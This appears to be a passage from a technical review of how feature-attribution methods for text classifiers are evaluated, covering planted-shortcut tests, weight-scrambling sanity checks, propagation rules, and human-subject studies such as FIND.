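In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) replaced human judgement with a controlled difference between sentences. They wrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Aunt". A classifier has to identify the version, and only the altered words can help. Attributions for BERT matched those words better when more of its layers were trained on the task, especially the layer that holds the word vectors. However, BERT might associate another word with one gender because of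 its earlier training, and a faithful attribution would then lose points for highlighting that word. Wilming and colleagues accept this because they are testing whether explanations identify words related to the label in the data, not only words the model used.

### Planted shortcuts

Training the classifier on a planted clue gives stronger evidence of which words it used. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added artificial tokens to film reviews and to Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest design, the token #0 or #1 determines the label, regardless of the rest of the text. In another, those tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the last, both #0 and #1 appear, and their order determines the label.

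The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. Two checks established that the models had learned the shortcut, both using a test set where all the labels followed it. Models trained on the enlarged datasets had to classify nearly every text correctly, and they scored at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data had to do no better than chance, and they scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

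Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of the planted tokens appeared at the top of each ranking, counting the top word for a single token and the top two for a pair. The table shows their results for long film reviews. The LSTM in the table is a recurrent network.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
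|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Gradient size did best on BERT, although it was among the weakest methods in the hybrid-document test. The tasks differ because the planted tokens are the strongest influence in the text, so a method can find them without knowing which class they support. In a hybrid document, a method whose scores have no sign can easily pick strong evidence for the wrong class.

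Bastings and colleagues did not test a CNN, and they warn that results may differ for other architectures. Only the single-token design clearly suits a one-layer CNN with a linear head. A planted token that appears once has no close competitor at max-pooling, so the trace, gradient times input and leave-one-out should all rank it first.

The ordered pair would not work, because the tokens can be up to 50 positions apart and max-pooling discards their order. The token in context is also a problem, because a linear head adds up the pooled values and so cannot make the effect of #1 depend on a token elsewhere in the text. The network might still pass both checks using only #0 and #1, because every text in the shortcut test set contains the third token. A faithful attribution would then lose points for leaving that token out.

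None of the three designs plants two interchangeable tokens in the same text, which would be a harder test for a max-pooling network. If each token gave the same filter a score of 5, removing either one would leave the pooled value at 5, so leave-one-out would assign both tokens zero importance.

### Less obvious shortcuts

Real shortcuts are rarely as reliable as an artificial token. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as shortcuts in two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews. During training, one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The planted names appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews but had a large effect on the language model GPT-2.

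| Review | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78% correct | 84.09% correct | 54.30% correct |
| Negative | 33.43% correct | 69.91% correct | 87.41% correct |

Eshuijs and colleagues then took 1,000 positive reviews and compared each method's scores for the "bad" actor's name and for a random name in the same place. This test is stricter than checking whether the "bad" name ranks high, because a method that highlights every name would fail it. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. A new method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to words, matched LIME on the overlap between the two sets of scores and left a wider gap between their averages. This method relies on parts of a transformer that a CNN does not have.

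In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) changed the sentiment of sentences by adding a clause to neutral ones or deleting the only sentiment word from others. They tested whether attributions identified the internal features of GPT-2 that responded to the edit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attributions scored 0.792 for added clauses but only 0.520 for deleted words. An exact trace through a CNN has a similar limitation, because it covers only the words that are present.

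The edits also did not always have the intended effect. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions. In the remaining cases, even a perfect attribution might not have matched the intended cause.

*XAI-Units* (2025) makes the general objection that attributions derived from artificial data may not match what an imperfectly trained model learned. Hand-built models avoid this problem because the builder knows every weight, but they do not settle what counts as the right attribution. Every weight in the running example is known, yet the trace, leave-one-out and Shapley values still give different attributions for "great".

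In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) define a component's true importance as the change in output when it is removed. They built artificial images, tables and time series that still look normal after a component is removed, and found significant limitations in nine common methods. For a max-pooling text classifier, their definition would make leave-one-out correct by construction and give "good" no importance.

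### Scrambling the weights

Another kind of test does not require knowing which words caused a prediction. If researchers replace a network's learned weights with random ones and the attribution barely changes, the attribution cannot explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on image classifiers, randomizing one layer after another, starting from the output. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the explanations with those of normally trained networks.

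Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In their attributions, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had random weights, but the signs had changed, and the rank correlation with the original attribution fell to about zero.

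This can happen in a text classifier. In the running example, swapping the sizes of the two head weights and reversing their signs changes the positive score from 1.2A − 1.0B to −1.0A + 1.2B.

| Word | Trace, original head | Trace, altered head |
|---|---|---|
| great | 2.4 | −2.0 |
| cast | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| good | 0 | 0 |
| songs | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −2.0 | 2.4 |
| plot | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The cosine similarity between the two columns is −0.98. With absolute values it is 0.98, because the head doesn't affect which n-grams are selected. A display that uses one colour for all important words would therefore look almost the same for two opposite classifiers. The original version of Text Deconvolution Saliency ignores the head, so its output would be identical for both.

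In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the scrambling test on text, using BERT and integrated gradients. The median cosine similarity between the new word scores and the originals was close to zero. They explain that word vectors have no visible structure like the outline of a bird, and that positive and negative values cancel when added up for each word. This suggests that the image results do not carry over directly to text, although the experiment did not include a text CNN.

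Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since an attribution can depend on the weights and still be wrong. Whether a method passes also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

### Why some propagation rules ignore later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many rules for passing relevance backwards fail the scrambling test on image networks, although DeepLIFT passes. The rules that fail include the z+ rule, common versions of the alpha-beta rule, guided backpropagation and deconvolution.

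The z+ rule fails because it uses only positive contributions. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and repeating this tends to erase differences in the starting relevance. Suppose every layer has two units. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% and 60%. The table shows the effect of applying these shares at every layer.

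| Layers passed | All relevance starts at unit 1 | All relevance starts at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

After three layers, the starting point has little effect on the attribution. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long chain of such steps normally converges, so later layers can change only the attribution's overall scale. In the image network VGG-16, the z+ rule produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT avoids the problem by letting positive and negative relevance affect each other, and it failed when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction.

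The epsilon rule, which Arras and colleagues used for text, is not one of the methods that failed. Sixt and colleagues treat it as a gradient method because, without its stabiliser, it is equivalent to gradient times input. It keeps negative contributions, so its results do not converge the way those of the failed methods do.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a different explanation for the failures in image networks. It proposes that the maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than the importance of each input. On that view, a map may still be informative, but its values should not be read as contributions to a class score.

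A one-layer text classifier has too few steps for this convergence, even under the z+ rule. In the running example, the original head assigns all the relevance to "great" and "cast", while the altered head assigns it all to "dull" and "plot". The risk is greater in text networks with many stacked convolutions or hidden layers.

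## What people can do with the highlighted words

Tests with hybrid documents, planted tokens and scrambled weights involve no human readers, so they cannot show whether highlighted words help people. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested this by asking people to make decisions from explanations of CNN predictions. One network classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and 367 online workers judged its explanations. Another sorted arXiv abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics, and 121 graduates and postgraduate students from these fields and engineering judged its explanations.

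Each participant did one of three tasks.

| Task | What participants saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Spot the worse model | A text, the class two networks both predicted, and each network's top three words or phrases | Which network is more reasonable |
| 2. Guess the prediction | The top three words or phrases, without the text | Which class the text belongs to |
| 3. Correct an uncertain prediction | The predicted class, the probabilities, and three words or phrases for and three against, without the text | The true class |

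Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. Confident answers scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and hesitant answers scored 0.5 or −0.5. In the first two tasks, participants could also state no preference, which scored 0. In the second task, the right answer was the class the network had predicted, even if the prediction was wrong.

The table shows the average scores for nine explanation methods. Two of them highlight text at random, and Grad-CAM-Text credits whole winning n-grams.

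| Method | Task 1, reviews | Task 1, abstracts | Task 2, reviews | Task 2, abstracts | Task 3, reviews | Task 3, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
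| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

### Decision trees that imitate the head

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni devised the decision-tree method for networks with a hidden layer in the head, like the ones they tested. The method trains one decision tree per class to reproduce the network's predictions. Each tree classifies through a series of yes-or-no tests, each checking whether one pooled value is above a threshold.

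To explain a prediction, the program follows the text's path through the tree for the predicted class and collects the n-grams whose pooled values pass the thresholds. An n-gram counts as evidence for the prediction if its filter's values correlate most strongly with the score for that class, and as evidence against it otherwise.

The two trees for reviews had about 5,500 nodes each and were up to 45 levels deep, while those for abstracts had between 325 and 565 nodes. The running example suggests why a tree can grow so large. Its network predicts "positive" when 1.2A is greater than B, but each split in a tree can test only A or B, not both, so the tree has to approximate a sloping boundary with many small steps.

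Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that tree size reflects the complexity of the network and the task. However, trees also tend to grow with the amount of training data, and the review trees were trained on 100,000 texts, compared with only 6,000 for the abstract trees. The trees' predictions also differed from the network's on about 15% of reviews, and in those cases a tree's path cannot explain the network's prediction.

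### Spotting the worse model

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni made a worse network for reviews by stopping training after one pass through the data. This lowered its macro F1, which gives every class equal weight, from 0.90 to 0.81. For abstracts, they trained the worse network on only one narrow subfield per class, such as quantum physics for physics, which lowered macro F1 from 0.94 to 0.85.

On reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting, and the workers barely agreed with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On abstracts, phrases chosen by LRP scored 0.24 and those chosen by DeepLIFT scored 0.22 when both networks were right, but neither method helped when both networks were wrong. Participants tended to prefer the network with more highlighted text, and some penalised highlights that broke up a sentence oddly.

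This result does not show that the attributions were unfaithful. The two networks always predicted the same class for the text, and a poorly trained network may still rely on sensible words in many reviews. Three words from a single review may not reveal how the networks differ.

### Guessing the predicted class

In the second task, LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees did far better than LRP and DeepLIFT. The gap was widest for misclassified reviews, where LIME scored 0.64 and single words chosen by LRP scored −0.01.

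A method could do well on this task without examining the network's filters. For example, a program could keep a list of words typical of each class, look up the network's prediction, and highlight any words from the matching list. In "great cast good songs dull plot", it would highlight "great" and "good", and readers would guess "positive", even though "good" contributed nothing to the score.

A faithful explanation can also score badly because it leads participants to guess the network's prediction wrong. For example, if an explanation accurately showed that the Yelp filter had treated "go wrong" as praise, a participant who saw only "go" and "wrong" would guess that the review was negative.

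The scores also depend on how a method displays its results. LRP scored 0.13 on reviews with single words and 0.26 with phrases, although both versions use the same relevance values. LIME did better than LRP with people, but in the hybrid-document test LRP came close to a variant of LIME. Part of LIME's advantage with people may come from explaining the probability instead of a single class score. The human task measures how easily people recognise the highlighted words as signs of the predicted class. This is useful for designing a display, but it is not a measure of faithfulness.

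*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when language models take the place of people. The models had to predict a text classifier's outputs after studying examples and explanations. The classifier had mislabeled half the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. Yet with only a task description and the class names, a model could score above 70% on several datasets, evidently because it made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations made little difference.

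Poché and colleagues then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" to prevent this kind of guessing. The best-scoring explanation simply named the hidden class. It beat every method that explained the classifier through higher-level concepts, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using curves instead of text. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether one stretch contained a peak or a dip. The highlighting showed where to look but did not reveal the class. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves and then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

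| Share of the highlighting on the right stretch | Average accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so inaccurate highlighting removed most of the benefit. The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that someone understands the model. People's own impressions were no more reliable, since 37% of the group with the least accurate highlighting said they understood how the AI worked. These results may not carry over to text, where readers can use what they know about language.

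### Correcting and judging predictions

We would expect the near-zero averages in the third task if participants mostly accepted the network's predictions. Half the predictions were wrong, so someone who accepted all of them with equal confidence would score zero. With random words highlighted, participants scored 0.53 on correctly classified reviews and −0.43 on misclassified ones.

The best result was 0.17, for LRP phrases on abstracts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that these explanations helped partly because the evidence for wrong predictions was unconvincing. In one case, the network gave physics a probability of 0.48 and the true class, computer science, 0.07. LRP listed "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics, but a participant recognised these as computer science terms and confidently chose the right class.

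LRP phrases helped people confirm correct predictions but did not help them fix wrong ones. On correctly classified abstracts, LRP phrases scored 0.60 on average and random phrases scored 0.29. On misclassified abstracts, the averages were nearly the same, at −0.26 for LRP phrases and −0.25 for random ones. Each figure comes from 50 texts with one answer per text, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

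In practice, people can usually read the whole text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in *AI Knows Best?* with 47 trained tutors and 48 other people, who judged whether a tutor's message praised a student effectively. The participants saw labels from the language model GPT-4, 80% of which were correct, with or without highlighting.

| Group | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, label and highlighting | Time per message, label only | Time per message, label and highlighting |
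|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 70.3% | 70.7% | 5.9 s | 11.1 s |
| Others | 74.2% | 76.2% | 6.9 s | 12.6 s |

Highlighting had no significant effect on accuracy but nearly doubled the time people took. Both groups would have done better if they had accepted every label. GPT-4 chose the highlighted words when prompted to mark effective praise, so the study tests highlighting as a format, not the value of an accurate trace.

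People may also prefer a written explanation to highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two explanations of why a product review was real or fake. One highlighted words using LRP, and the other was a short text written by ChatGPT. On average, participants rated the text better on every measure, with scores from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (text much better).

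However, the two formats explained different models. LRP traced the predictions of a trained fake-review classifier, while ChatGPT judged the reviews itself and then justified its verdicts. Naveed and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to give a convincing explanation based on cues that people had mentioned in interviews. They did not measure whether either format improved people's decisions, so their result is about how plausible the explanations seemed.

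### Switching off filters that look wrong

Highlighting one text at a time shows little of the model as a whole. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) showed people what each filter responds to across the training data. They used CNNs with 30 filters and a linear head. For each filter, they traced the pooled values back to the n-grams that produced them and displayed those n-grams as a word cloud, with larger type for higher values.

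Online workers then said which class, if any, each cloud suggested. If the majority answer did not match the class that the head's weights favoured, the program switched the filter off. The class scores became

s = (W ⊙ Q)p + b

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and Q contains zeros in the columns of the disabled filters and ones elsewhere. The program then retrained the head on the original data and left the filters unchanged.

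Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether people could recognise useful filters. They trained three networks on only 500 Yelp reviews, so that some filters would be poor, and ranked the filters by how well the workers' answers matched the head's weights. Accuracy was 72.0% with all the filters on. It fell to 66.0% without the ten best-ranked filters and to 69.5% without the middle ten, but rose to 74.2% without the ten worst. That rise is small compared with the variation between the three networks. On a task with four product categories, switching off the worst ten lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 81.7%, and switching off the best ten lowered it to 73.8%.

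The next experiment was an attempt to reduce gender bias. One set of networks classified short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and another detected abusive posts. Bias was measured separately for false positives and false negatives. Each score is the sum of the differences between the error rate on texts mentioning each gender and the overall error rate, so 0 means no bias.

| Task | Who chose | Filters off | Macro F1 | False-positive bias | False-negative bias |
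|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Online workers | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive posts | Nobody | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive posts | Online workers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abusive posts | One annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

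The workers kept filters for phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which concern both gender and occupation. The annotator was stricter and switched off every filter whose main phrases contained gendered words. For abusive posts, the workers' choices increased the bias, while the annotator's reduced it but lowered macro F1 more than the workers' did.

A third experiment tested networks on texts unlike their training data. Networks trained to separate forum posts about Christianity from posts about atheism had learned to associate names such as "Keith" and "Schneider" with atheism. Switching off about 14 filters, chosen from the workers' answers, lowered macro F1 on similar forum posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on web pages about the same topics from 0.731 to 0.799. The gains were much smaller for networks trained on clothing reviews. Switching off six filters, including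 one for phrases like "my 3 year old", raised macro F1 on music reviews from 0.695 to 0.701.

### What an improved model says about the trace

If people switch off a filter because of its phrases and the model improves as expected, that is some evidence that the phrases show what the filter detects. But switching off a third or more of the filters and retraining the head might improve results on unfamiliar texts no matter which filters people choose. The bias and web-page experiments cannot rule this out because they included no comparison with randomly chosen filters.

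The bias results provide some of the missing evidence. For surgeons and nurses, the workers and the annotator switched off nearly the same number of filters, and macro F1 fell by nearly the same amount, but the annotator's choices left much less bias. For abusive posts, switching off 12 filters increased the bias. The choice of filters therefore mattered, and the word clouds gave enough information to choose well. The web-page result is weaker evidence because it has no such comparison, although the drop on forum posts would be expected if the filters had detected names that were useful only in those posts.

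A similar experiment with recurrent networks gives some further support. A recurrent network's feature does not trace back to a single n-gram, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built the clouds from the words with the highest and lowest relevance. On Yelp, however, switching off the middle-rated features hurt performance more than switching off the best-rated ones. The researchers suspect the clouds did not describe the features accurately. The features also overlapped heavily, which would make any ranking harder to confirm.

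Even for CNNs, the evidence covers only part of the trace. Tracing a pooled value back to the n-gram that produced it is exact by construction, so these experiments mainly test whether people can interpret the phrases. They do not test how a method divides an n-gram's score among its words, because the clouds show whole n-grams.

Any improvement also has to be measured on test data, because people's impressions of it can be wrong. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed people a simulated classifier that sorted textbook passages by topic. Some participants only marked its answers right or wrong, while others also corrected its list of relevant words. Correcting the words had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All groups thought the classifier had become more accurate over three rounds, although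 it had not changed.
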